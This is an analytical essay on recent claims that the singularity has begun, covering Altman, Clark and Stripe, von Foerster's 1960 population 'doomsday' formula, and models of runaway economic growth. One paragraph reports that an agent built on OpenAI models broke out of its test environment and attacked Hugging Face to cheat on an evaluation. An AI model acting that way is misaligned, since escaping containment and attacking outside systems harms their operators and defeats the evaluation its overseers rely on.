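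The claim that there will be an intelligence explosion is hard to refute quickly. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes separate loops in which AI improves AI software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, because training a new model takes less time than building a factory. A few years of slow progress in software would therefore count against an explosion driven by software alone, but the slower loops might still produce one later. Smith reported in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026) that people in San Francisco who discuss AI safety were still arguing about whether self-improving machines were near.

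### The announcements by Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Clark

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used three of the four senses in a short essay from June 2025, *The Gentle Singularity*. He opened by declaring that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Further on, he called the use of AI tools to build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". This is a cautious claim about an intelligence explosion, because he distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code unaided. Near the end, he placed humanity on "one smooth curve" of exponential progress, which always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This is the accelerating change sense, and it fits badly with his opening because an exponential curve has no special point to pass.

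News reports mixed the senses further. In *Past the event horizon?*, Kahn (2025) wrote in Fortune that Altman meant the event horizon "at which AI begins to improve itself". This treats a limit on prediction as the start of a feedback loop. Altman expected society to adapt rather than its institutions to break down. He thought whole classes of jobs would disappear, but that people can adjust to almost anything and would gradually arrive at a new social contract.

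In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and added that "this is the moment". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that an agent powered by two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment the week before and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to cheat on an evaluation. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about this incident and other advances.

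Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident did not qualify. He said that in a real singularity, AI would also set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. These models, he said, were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson's test is independence from human control, which is not one of the four senses. An intelligence explosion could in principle occur among machines that still follow human instructions.

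*Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Musk had already said in January that "we have entered the singularity". The remark is too short to show which sense of the term he meant. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, more modestly told a Stanford podcast that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". This suggests gradual acceleration, with the singularity itself still ahead, but it assumes that a singularity is coming, which is in dispute.

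Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a longer case in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) defines the singularity as a time when AI drastically speeds up science and technology as a whole, so that people find it hard to keep up. This definition mainly describes accelerating change. Clark said that convincing evidence had appeared during the year: AI systems had proposed solutions to famous mathematical problems, researchers had used AI to design viruses from scratch, and AI could increasingly run laboratory equipment remotely. At Anthropic, he said, researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

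Clark contrasted these examples with a half century in which most countries employed many more researchers but each researcher produced less. A reversal of that trend would strongly support his claim. His examples show that AI can do frontier research in several fields, which is a slightly different claim. Whether science as a whole has sped up depends on how much useful knowledge it produces for the effort put in, and the amount of code a company writes is a poor measure of that.

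In the lecture, Clark said that AI was contributing to its own development, but he did not claim that an intelligence explosion had already happened. In a conversation recorded by Wisdom of Crowds in June, he had named 2028, if pressed, as the year when recursive self-improvement might arrive. But he called his lecture "Inside the Event Horizon" and quoted Vinge's description of a point where "our models must be discarded", both of which fit the horizon sense of the singularity.

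### What Stripe's figures show

In a letter to investors on 19 August 2026, Stripe, which handles payments for more than five million businesses, wrote that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity" (Stripe, 2026). The company called the term fuzzy and distanced itself from "millenarian forecasts", saying it had simply seen a large change in long-run trends, such as the rate at which people start new firms. Kahn's quotation of the letter omits "we decided", which makes the company's working assumption read like a statement of fact.

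In the first half of 2026, Stripe's net revenue was 41% higher than a year earlier and its free cash flow was 43% higher. Its billing product grew by 71%, and the number of active loans to its customers rose by 49%. Stripe also told Kahn that new sign-ups had risen by 50%, the biggest jump in its history, and that incorporations through Atlas, its service for setting up companies, had more than doubled. The median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50% more than the median business that joined in 2025 had earned at the same stage.

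Revenue growing 41% a year doubles about every two years. A single growth rate cannot show acceleration, but the record jump in sign-ups suggests that some of Stripe's business did accelerate. The fastest growth in the letter is at OpenRouter, a company Stripe was buying, which directs customers' requests to different AI models. Its customers' use of tokens, the small units of text that models process, had grown by 9% a week since January. At that rate, token use doubles every eight weeks and multiplies by 88 in a year, but that is still only exponential growth.

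Stripe's customers are also not typical of the economy. The company acknowledged that innovative businesses are more likely to choose it. *Stripe's "Singularity" and the Divergence from Adyen*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, compares Stripe with Adyen, a Dutch payment company that serves more established firms and grew by 21% in the same half-year. The newsletter adds that Stripe's recent acquisitions may account for some of its growth, and that the US Congressional Budget Office expects the American economy to grow by less than 2% a year. *The silicon god delusion*, a newsletter from FT Alphaville, describes AI's effects on national productivity and employment as barely visible so far.

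The surge in new firms also appears in data from outside Stripe. Kahn cites a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of US Census Bureau figures, which found that the number of one-person firms had risen 20% since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. The institute attributes the rise to AI agents that let people run a company without hiring anyone. So Stripe has good evidence of faster growth in one part of the economy, and some evidence that AI caused it.

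The figures do not establish a prediction horizon. Stripe wrote that the world was becoming harder to predict, but also that it was "clear that the global economy is going to grow a great deal". It invited investors to imagine a world economy of a quadrillion dollars, roughly ten times its present size. At 3% a year, a common growth rate, the economy would reach that size in about 78 years without a singularity.

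Stripe's figures also don't show institutions breaking down. Atlas accounts for more than a quarter of new companies incorporated in Delaware, and each relies on a public registry, courts to enforce its contracts and money its customers will accept. Stripe did mention new kinds of theft and fraud, but its figures otherwise show legal and financial institutions handling much more business than before, which is evidence that they still work.

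### Forecasting beyond a horizon

Altman and Clark both announced an event horizon and then forecast what lay beyond it. Altman expected systems that could "figure out novel insights" in 2026, perhaps robots that could do real-world tasks in 2027, and wildly abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s. Clark told his audience to expect faster science, great wealth and potentially great peril, but focused mostly on the benefits. If the strong form of the horizon claim were true, neither these forecasts nor forecasts of disaster would be worth anything.

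A weaker horizon, which hides only the details, still allows forecasts. Someone who cannot foresee any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will beat an amateur. Similarly, a forecaster might expect AI to find new medicines without being able to name any. But the chess prediction works because Deep Blue is designed to win and the rules stay fixed. To predict that people will benefit from superhuman machines, a forecaster has to assume that the machines will pursue ends people want and that something will ensure people share in the gains.

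Altman made both of these assumptions explicit. He wanted developers first to solve the alignment problem, meaning to guarantee that AI systems act on what people really want over the long term. Then he wanted superintelligence to become cheap and widely available, and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. He added "good governance" to the conditions for abundance. Clark's benefits likewise depend on "proper foresight and restraint". These benefits therefore require governments and other institutions that still function after the singularity has begun, so neither man could consistently promise them while using the word "singularity" in Ulam's sense.

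One of Altman's forecasts has already proved correct. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers written by an AI model, which, according to Kahn, addressed more than 370 outstanding problems. If humanity had passed a strict prediction horizon by June 2025, Altman should not have been able to predict such a development and its year. But he knew what his own company was building, and one correct forecast over eighteen months is weak evidence about the 2030s.

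Some philosophers have argued for a horizon on more general grounds. The writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb imagined a Stone Age forecaster who has to predict the wheel, and pointed out that anyone who could describe a wheel would already know how to build one. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, quotes a similar argument from the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi. She says that nobody can specify the operations by which a machine would build machines smarter than people, so claims that this is likely by 2030 are baseless. Häggström replies that the argument proves too much. Altman's forecast supports Häggström, since Altman predicted that machines would produce new insights without knowing what the insights would be. People can sometimes foresee what a technology will do before anyone knows exactly how, though this does not make 2030 the right date.

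### Quiggin's knife-edge

Two days after Clark's lecture, the economist John Quiggin replied to this kind of optimism in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026). He joked that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always 20 years away. By then, AI systems had solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so the joke was already out of date for at least one field. His economic argument is better, and he had first made it 21 years earlier in *Singularity draft review* (2005), his assessment of Kurzweil's book.

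The argument depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how strongly people respond to a change in its price. If the price halves and people buy three times as much computing, they spend 50% more in total, and the elasticity is above one. If they buy only one and a half times as much, they spend 25% less, and the elasticity is below one.

If the elasticity is above one, computing takes up a growing share of the economy as it gets cheaper, and more and more industries begin to improve at the pace of computers. Quiggin's example was communications, where technical progress in the parts that went digital jumped from 4 or 5% a year to 70% around 1990. He wrote that a few years of 70% growth across the economy would make most economic calculations irrelevant. If the elasticity is below one, computing becomes almost free and stops contributing much to growth, which then depends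 on industries where progress is slow. The usual growth rate of about 3% continues only if the elasticity stays very close to one, a narrow condition that economists call a knife-edge.

Quiggin suggested one reason why it might stay there. In weather forecasting and similar problems, each further step in accuracy takes several times as much computing as the one before, so falling computing prices bring only steady improvement. In 2005 he put the elasticity slightly above one. He was not convinced that the singularity was near, but unlike most of Kurzweil's critics, he did not rule out extremely fast growth.

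Quiggin (2026) returned to the question on 29 November in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, which set out two possibilities. In the first, superintelligent agents become a reality and AI grows until it takes over the economy. In the second, AI transforms fields such as coding and mathematics but leaves others largely unchanged. Society still gains a good deal in this case, but investors lose most of the money they have put into data centres. Quiggin found the second possibility a bit more plausible but added that "no one can tell for sure".

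OpenRouter's growth does not decide between them, because Stripe reported how many tokens customers used and not what they paid. If the price of a token fell as quickly as use rose, spending would stay flat. Quiggin's argument is also only about accelerating change. It shows that very rapid progress in computing does not have to spread to the whole economy, but it doesn't show whether institutions could cope if it did.

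### Whom the story serves

James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, argued in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema magazine, December 2025) that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it. In his view, by warning of a catastrophe that only they can prevent, they make themselves indispensable, attract investment and avoid democratic oversight. He argued that governments meanwhile prepare for hypothetical future systems and neglect the software that already directs warehouse workers or helps police decide where to patrol. He called the constant repetition of these forecasts "the manufacture of inevitability", and said the fundamental question was who benefits when people believe them.

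O'Sullivan's history is less reliable than his account of the incentives. He wrote that Ulam recalled von Neumann speaking of machines that improve their own design, but Ulam's sentence does not mention machines. He conceded that theorists of superintelligence had clarified questions of control and long-term risk that later proved useful to policymakers.

His argument fits the Stripe letter fairly well. Stripe gave the singularity's unpredictability as a reason to stay private, and Primack and Lawler (2026), in *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun*, inferred that it had postponed going public indefinitely. In the same letter, Stripe announced its purchase of OpenRouter, which Primack and Lawler reported had cost more than $8 billion, mostly in Stripe stock. The argument fits Clark less neatly. He works for a company that sells AI, but he described himself as an agent in the events he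 was narrating and spoke of his own culpability. He also asked for restraint, which he would have had little reason to do if he thought the outcome inevitable.

Other critics compare the singularity with religious prophecy. The Social Science Research Council's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) finds that several technology leaders write that humanity has just entered, or is about to enter, a new stage of its existence. The essay points to creed-like passages, such as the investor Marc Andreessen's "we believe in fulfilling our full potential". Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, describes a dream in which technology repairs a broken world and frees people from their mortal bodies. Farrell (2026), in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, makes a related comparison in a review of a book that opens with Yudkowsky's hopes for perfect health and immortality.

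The comparison is most damaging when no evidence could disprove the claim. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that in Altman's gradual version, people could treat each new AI capability as another sign that the singularity has arrived. Altman also expected daily life to keep feeling manageable, so an uneventful year would fit his account as well as an astonishing one.

But a belief's resemblance to prophecy is better evidence of how people hold it than of whether it is true. *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* (Robbins, 2026) likens today's talk of an AI apocalypse to a sermon of 1014, in which Archbishop Wulfstan of York warned the English that the world was nearing its end. He was wrong about that, but the kingdom's government really had failed. Viking armies had burned Oxford, and King Æthelred had fled to Normandy.

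A claim can be true even if it benefits the person who makes it. OpenAI benefits when its models prove theorems, but other people can check the proofs. A speaker's interest matters more when outsiders cannot check the evidence, as with Stripe's internal figures or the amount of code that Anthropic's researchers write. In those cases, that interest is a good reason to look for independent data, such as the census figures on new firms.

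O'Sullivan's partial answer to this is that predictions can help bring about what they predict. If investors believe superintelligence is coming, money and researchers move towards it and away from other kinds of AI, and the forecast becomes more likely to come true. An announcement that the singularity has begun could therefore turn out to be correct partly because people believed it, which would not show that the singularity had been inevitable.

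## A dated singularity that did not arrive: world population, 1960 to 2026

The most famous forecast of a singularity on a particular day was about world population. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a paper in *Science*, calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years. Von Foerster was a physicist, and all three worked in the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department. In October 2026 the world had about 8.3 billion people. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, reported that demographers in dozens of countries were now more worried about falling birth rates.

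The forecast is a useful test case because its formula gives a population for every year before 2026. The formula predicted population well for about thirty years.

### A coalition against nature

The paper defines a population's productivity as its birth rate minus its death rate. Biologists usually assumed that productivity falls as a population becomes denser, because its members compete for food and become easier prey. That assumption gives the logistic curve, which had fitted fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well but had fitted human populations badly. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* recounts how Raymond Pearl and others predicted a series of ceilings for the world's population, which grew past each of them.

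Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate. Creatures that communicate poorly have to compete, and what one gains another mostly loses. People can form coalitions, until the whole population acts like one player in a two-person game against nature. A larger coalition has more ways to reduce dangers and improve living conditions, so productivity might rise with numbers:

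a = a₀N¹ᐟᵏ

Here a is productivity, N is the population, and a₀ and k are constants fitted to the data. If k is exactly 1, growth is hyperbolic. The paper offered this relation only tentatively and did not measure communication or coalitions. A good fit would therefore support the growth law more than the proposed explanation for it.

The data were 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was

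N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ⁰·⁹⁹

where τ is the number of years left before 2026.87. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The fitted k was 0.990, give or take 0.009, so the curve was very nearly a pure hyperbola.

The paper's general formula for the doubling time is (1 − 2⁻¹ᐟᵏ)τ, which comes to 0.503τ, so each doubling takes about half the time remaining. (The paper prints the constant as 0.445, but its modelled population would grow by only 79% in 0.445τ.) The table compares the formula with what happened, using mid-year values.

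| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula's doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 33 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 26 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 18 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | about 6 | 13 |
| 2016 | 17.7 | about 7.5 | 5.2 |
| 2023 | 53.8 | 8.1 | 1.7 |

The actual figures for 1960 and 2000 come from Hilotin's *‘Population bomb’*, and the one for 1974 comes from Hart's *News just in* (2026). The United Nations figure for 1990 comes from Cohen's *How Many People Can Earth Hold?* (1992), and the World Bank figure for 2023 comes from Yakovenko.

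Von Foerster and colleagues were confident about the date. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the data of his time, could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They thought their own prediction was accurate to within about ten years, because they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation. But that 4% is a share of the calendar years since the birth of Christ, and over those extra years their extrapolation took the population from three billion to infinity.

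Run backwards, the formula puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The paper treats this as a joke and explains that the assumption about communication is meaningless that far back. The formula evidently had a limited range, and the fit could not show how far into the future it would hold.

### The birthday and the "peoplo-stat"

The fitted date falls in mid-November 2026, but the margin of error was 5.5 years either way, giving a range from mid-2021 to mid-2032. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Newsweek that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday (Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) quotes a contemporary New York Times account, according to which von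 Foerster searched the middle of the range for a suitable date and found a Friday the thirteenth.

He did not expect an infinite population either. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* explained to readers at the time that he was using the equation to show, in a way that would get attention, that any population growing at an accelerating rate is heading for trouble. (The magazine added that he was the father of three.)

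The paper's argument about what to do is more serious. Von Foerster and colleagues agreed with the optimists of their day that technology would keep feeding people for at least three more generations, but they expected their descendants to be "squeezed to death" instead of starving. Malthus had expected famine and disease to limit population. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people now lived in an environment largely of their own making and need not wait for nature to stop them. People could set up a "peoplo-stat" to control population as a thermostat controls temperature. Since nobody wanted to shorten lives, it would have to cut the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family. The researchers listed legislation and heavy taxes on larger families among the possible means, and expected the task to be extraordinarily difficult.

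Historians have had trouble deciding how serious von Foerster was. For *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern (2026) went through his papers at the University of Illinois. Von Foerster had trained as a magician in Austria and was a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, and MacEachern sees the influence of both in the article. An early draft had humanity "choke" to death, a less funny wording than the published one. Von Foerster never admitted to joking. He was later fooled by someone else's deadpan letter, which Science planned to print, and had to revise his withering reply in a hurry when he learned that the letter was in jest.

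The archive also holds a letter from a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who had read about the article in TIME. She wrote that if women could have only the children they wanted, overpopulation would soon stop being a problem. She described unwanted pregnancies among women she knew of, and her own in middle age. Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly and would use what influence he had. MacEachern does not think the reply settles what the article meant by control, which could have included coercion. But the woman had named a mechanism that could slow population growth, which the equation lacked.

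Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that the paper's larger point was that complex systems adapt, so past data cannot predict their future. This reading fits von Foerster's interest in self-organising systems, and Rocha could ask him about it, but it fits the text less well. The paper confidently argues that technology will keep up because it has done so for a hundred generations, which is exactly the kind of induction that Rocha thinks it was written to mock. Rocha also recalls a simpler aim, that people should act on population growth before the planet's limits did, and the text directly supports this.

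### Ahead of schedule

According to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*, Ansley Coale wrote to Science in 1961 that most demographers had taken the paper for a joke and that its theory could not withstand scrutiny. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that he ask a physicist for help with the equations. The public health expert Harold Dorn predicted in 1962 that the forecast would prove unreliable in record time.

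Critics also pointed out that a population's doubling time cannot fall below the nine months of a pregnancy. This proves only that the formula must fail by 2025, when its predicted doubling time reaches nine months.

Later population growth made Dorn's joke look wrong. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two later articles in Science on the subject: James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). The second title was accurate, since the world had reached four billion people in 1974, about six years earlier than the formula predicted.

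Writers disagree about when the population diverged from the curve. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the start of the divergence to the 1960s. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) describes it as evident from the late 1970s. MacEachern told Newsweek that the equation began to lose accuracy only around 1993, and Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, also puts the failure in the 1990s.

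Separating population size from growth rate resolves most of the disagreement. According to Discover's *Ten Myths of Population*, growth peaked at around 2% a year in 1965. The formula's growth rate is 0.99/τ, which was 1.5% in 1960 and passed 2% in 1977. So from 1977 at the latest, the real population was growing more slowly than the formula predicted. But the real population had been about 12% above the formula's figure in 1974, and the formula's figure did not catch up until the early 1990s. Anyone who compared only the totals would have missed the slower growth for more than fifteen years.

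Moving the singular date later can hide a divergence for even longer. *Hominid evolution* (2010), which used a later date than the 1960 paper, reported that no significant deviation was yet clearly observable and called this alarming. The original formula gives a world population of about 11 billion for 2010, but the actual population was about 7 billion.

### More people, more ideas, more people

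In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer gave a more exact reason for accelerating growth by combining two assumptions. The first is that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it, so if everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast. The second, from Malthus, is that when better technology raises output per person above subsistence, people have more surviving children, and the population grows until output per person falls back to subsistence.

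In his simplest model, the amount of land is fixed, so doubling the number of workers less than doubles output. Output per person is then

y = A/N¹⁻ᵅ

where A is the level of technology, N is the population and α is a number between 0 and 1. Malthus's assumption keeps y constant. For that to happen, technology must grow at (1 − α) times the growth rate of the population. If α is two-thirds, for example, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people. The assumption about inventions makes the growth rate of technology equal to gN, where g is a constant. Putting the two together gives

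growth rate of N = gN/(1 − α)

This is the hyperbolic law, but Kremer derived it from a feedback loop instead of a coalition. More people produce more ideas, more ideas raise output, and more output supports more people.

Kremer found that population estimates reaching back a million years broadly agreed with this. He also used a test that did not depend on fitting a curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from one another. If larger populations invent faster, the largest region should have advanced fastest. By 1500 the regions did rank in the same order by technology as by size, with the Old World first and Tasmania last. The test supports the first link but does not prove it, because there are only a few such regions and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

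### The link that broke

The third link broke as birth rates fell. In 1960, Hart writes, women had five children on average, and there were 32 births a year per thousand people. Women now have 2.2 children on average, and there are 16 births a year per thousand people. The "peoplo-stat" was supposed to achieve almost exactly this, but it happened without any worldwide control mechanism.

As countries grew richer, families had fewer children, and higher output raised living standards, where it had once mostly increased the population. Kremer's fuller model allows for this by having population growth rise with income while people are poor and fall once they are well off. The other two links can still hold. Inventors can keep inventing and technology can keep raising output, but the extra output no longer leads to a proportionate increase in population.

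Shortage does not explain the slowdown. *Population decline* describes how farming improved enough for food production to rise along with the population, contrary to Paul Ehrlich's prediction in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that growth would overwhelm the food supply. *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth* finds that violence, poverty, hunger and disease seem not to have checked global growth, and that only a spreading decline in fertility has begun to slow it.

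Cohen told Newsweek that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation has no term for that choice, so his criticism of it is fair, but the paper does end with a call for society to have fewer children. Not all of the decline in fertility was voluntary, since China's government restricted many couples to one child for more than three decades. But fertility also fell far in countries that never had such a rule, including Japan and most of western Europe.

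The world's population took 48 years to grow from two billion to four billion and another 48 to reach eight billion, in 2022. Hart describes this as slowing down to exponential growth. Although the two doublings took equally long, the growth rate rose during most of the first and fell during most of the second.

### Refitting the curve

Yakovenko fitted better population estimates, covering 10,000 BCE to 2023, and found that a hyperbola still describes the three centuries from 1700 to 2000 well. Its singularity falls in 2030, about three years later than the date calculated in 1960. He also found that the population followed a slower curve before about 1700, with a singularity in 3130, whereas von Foerster had assumed that one hyperbola described all of history. Even a perfect fit to the data up to 1690 would therefore have given a date eleven centuries later than the fit to 1700–2000.

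Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Between 1700 and 2000, atmospheric carbon dioxide rose by about 17.7 parts per million for each additional billion people. The economist Javier Birchenall, whom Slashdot quotes, similarly thinks the 1960 paper extrapolated from exceptional circumstances.

After 2000 the population fell below Yakovenko's hyperbola as well. He therefore replaced the singularity with a peak:

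N = C/√((2030 − t)² + 32²)

where t is the year and C is a constant. Far from 2030 this is almost the same as the hyperbola, but the added 32² stops the denominator from reaching zero. The population then peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.82 billion by 2062.

The curve closely matches the population from 1700 to 2023, but there are good reasons not to trust its forecast. The formula is symmetrical, so the fall after 2030 mirrors the rise before it, but no data from after a peak exist to support that. The UN's count of 8.3 billion in 2026 is already slightly above Yakovenko's maximum, although he used World Bank figures, which run a little lower. The UN expects the peak in the mid-2080s, and Hart puts its expected height at 10.3 billion. Yakovenko accepts that the peak might come a decade or two later than 2030.

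His curve also wrongly implies that growth was fastest in about 1998, at roughly 1.6% a year. Growth actually peaked more than thirty years earlier, at about 2%. Yakovenko suggests that hyperbolic growth had to end as its timescale approached the length of a human life. That gives a plausible order of magnitude, but families were having fewer children long before the date on the curve.

A good fit to past data also does not determine the date of the singularity. Yakovenko reports that earlier researchers fitted data up to 2000 with singular dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 by changing the exponent slightly, from 0.88 to 1.01 to 1.14.

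Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, use a single equation in which growth speeds up with population if the parameter K is positive and slows down if K is negative. They find that K changed sign around 1970. If it became positive again, the population could run to infinity as early as 2053. In another scenario, the population halves by 2064, but only because they assume a crisis suddenly reduces the number of people the earth can support to two billion, which the population passed in the 1920s. Both results depend on a change the equation cannot predict. The equation describes the change around 1970 only because Zaccone and Trachenko change K by hand, and in 1960 nobody could have estimated the new value from the data.

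### A slowdown without a collapse

The population nearly tripled between 1960 and 2026 without the general breakdown that the title *Doomsday* suggests, and most of the world's states, courts and currencies kept working. Some states did fail, but growth also slowed in peaceful and prosperous countries, so those failures cannot explain the slowdown. Schools, hospitals and pension systems had to adapt first to many more people and then to fewer children. They are still adapting, and many governments are finding an ageing population harder to plan for than a growing one.

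Population growth depended on the decisions of hundreds of millions of families, and many of them had their own reasons to want fewer children. A couple who stop at two are no worse off because other couples have five. Other feedback loops may not slow down in this way. A company or an army that slows down alone may lose to a rival that does not, as Vinge argued about automation.

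## Whether economic output and AI capability follow a runaway curve

Population growth slowed because families had fewer children, but economic output also depends on machines and ideas, so it could in principle keep accelerating. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while humanity's earliest doublings may have taken thousands of years. Economists disagree about whether this acceleration came in a few large jumps or followed one smooth curve.

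### Separate eras or one curve

In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson modelled two million years of world output as a sequence of exponential growth eras: hunting, farming and industry. In his account, each new era's economy grew at least a hundred times faster than the last. If another era followed the same pattern, he suggested, output would double in a matter of days. Even if growth sped up by exactly a hundredfold from its 2000 to 2019 rate, output would double in about ten weeks.

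No single era of this kind reaches a singularity, but Roodman (2020) noted in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that an endless cascade of them would. Suppose each era has the same number of doublings and lasts a hundredth as long as the one before. If the first takes 10,000 years, the next two take 100 years and one year, and all the rest together take less than four days.

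Roodman himself fitted one equation to world output since 10,000 BCE:

growth rate of Y = sYᴮ + δ + a random shock

Here Y is world output, s is a constant and δ covers steady influences such as depreciation. B measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If B is above zero, output eventually reaches a singularity unless shocks or depreciation prevent it. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At 0.55, each doubling of output raises the first term by about 46%.

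Earlier researchers had mostly fitted a curve and treated gaps between it and the data as errors. Roodman's model instead includes random shocks at every moment, as models of financial markets do. Each shock changes the level from which all later growth starts, so an epidemic might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. The model produces a range of possible histories, and chance could in principle prevent an explosion. Starting from output in 2019, Roodman put the probability of no explosion at about 10⁻⁶⁹ and the median explosion date at 2047.

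He also simulated a more detailed economy without random shocks, to show how much small differences can matter. He started technology, capital and skills at 0.03117 in one run and 0.03107 in the other. The first economy exploded in about 1800, and the second never escaped poverty.

Roodman thinks the result may mean that output will increase greatly, most plausibly because of AI, though not to infinity, which the laws of physics rule out. The economy might instead implode if growth destroys something it needs, such as natural resources. Either way, he suspects the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries make it look.

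The 2047 date fits recent growth badly. Without shocks and depreciation, the time left before the singularity is one divided by B times the growth rate. For the singularity to be 28 years away in 2019, output would have had to be growing at about 6.5% a year. It grew at about 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019, which would put the singularity in about 2069. Roodman (2020) acknowledges in another version of the paper that both the surge of the nineteenth century and the steady growth of recent decades were unlikely under his model.

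### How much the old data can show

Ben Garfinkel, who commented on drafts of Roodman's paper, has objected that the ancient data are too poor to show whether growth followed a smooth hyperbola or a few separate exponentials. Estimates of world population before about 1500 are largely educated guesses, and estimates of output are mostly those guesses multiplied by an assumed income near subsistence. If population grew by 0.04% a year for five centuries but historians put the starting figure a fifth too low, they would calculate a growth rate of about 0.085%, more than twice the true one. Errors of that size could make growth appear to accelerate when it didn't, or hide a real acceleration.

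The fit of Roodman's model to the data gives some support to this objection. Most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the range the model predicted for them, but only about a fifth would if the model had the role of chance right. The historical series is much smoother than the model implies it should be. One possible reason is that scholars filled gaps in the record by assuming steady growth between the few dates they knew something about.

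In *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) fitted a hyperbola to world output from 700 to 2018. Their curve corresponds to a B of 0.5, close to Roodman's estimate, but the two studies use similar historical figures, so neither does much to confirm the other. Bellina and colleagues also found that the number of US patents grew only exponentially, and more slowly after about 1860. Patents are a crude count of inventions, but they give no sign that invention was accelerating when output grew fastest.

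Roodman has a better argument from theory. In standard growth models, output grows at a steady rate only if the economist assumes that some input, such as technology, grows at a fixed rate by itself. If output feeds back into every input, the models almost never produce steady growth. Diminishing returns to research don't necessarily prevent an explosion either. In Roodman's example, a constant level of output is stable only if the parameter for how past discoveries affect research productivity is below −9. American data from 1930 to 2015 suggest a value of about −3, which means that discoveries are getting harder to make, but not nearly enough to make constant output stable.

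Yet output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820 without lasting acceleration. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, offers an explanation for both the earlier acceleration and this steady growth: falling birth rates broke Kremer's loop, so extra output stopped producing extra inventors. On this account, fitting a curve to all of history and extending it to 2047 assumes a feedback loop that no longer works. AI could restore the loop if machines could replace researchers, because a company can use its income to buy more machines much faster than a society can raise more people.

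In a study first circulated in 2015, the economist William Nordhaus avoided the ancient data and worked out what modern statistics should look like if computing were driving the economy towards a singularity. Productivity growth would have to speed up. Computers would have to replace workers so easily that the owners of capital received a growing share of national income. Consumers would also have to spend a growing share of their money in the sectors with the fastest progress, which is John Quiggin's condition about the elasticity of demand.

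Nordhaus ran seven tests for an approaching singularity, and five came out negative. The other two showed trends toward one, but so slow that it would still be roughly a century away. He concluded that a singularity was not near. His data predate today's AI models, so the results are weak evidence about what these models will do, but economists can repeat the tests as new figures arrive. The tests are the most useful evidence on output so far, because they could have come out either way and do not depend on guesses about Bronze Age population.

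### How quickly the loop has to turn

A runaway process in AI research would show up in national statistics only after it had spread to the rest of the economy. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would begin in the laboratory, with machines designing better machines. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examined what this loop would need to reach a vertical asymptote, a date at which the formula for capability gives an infinite value.

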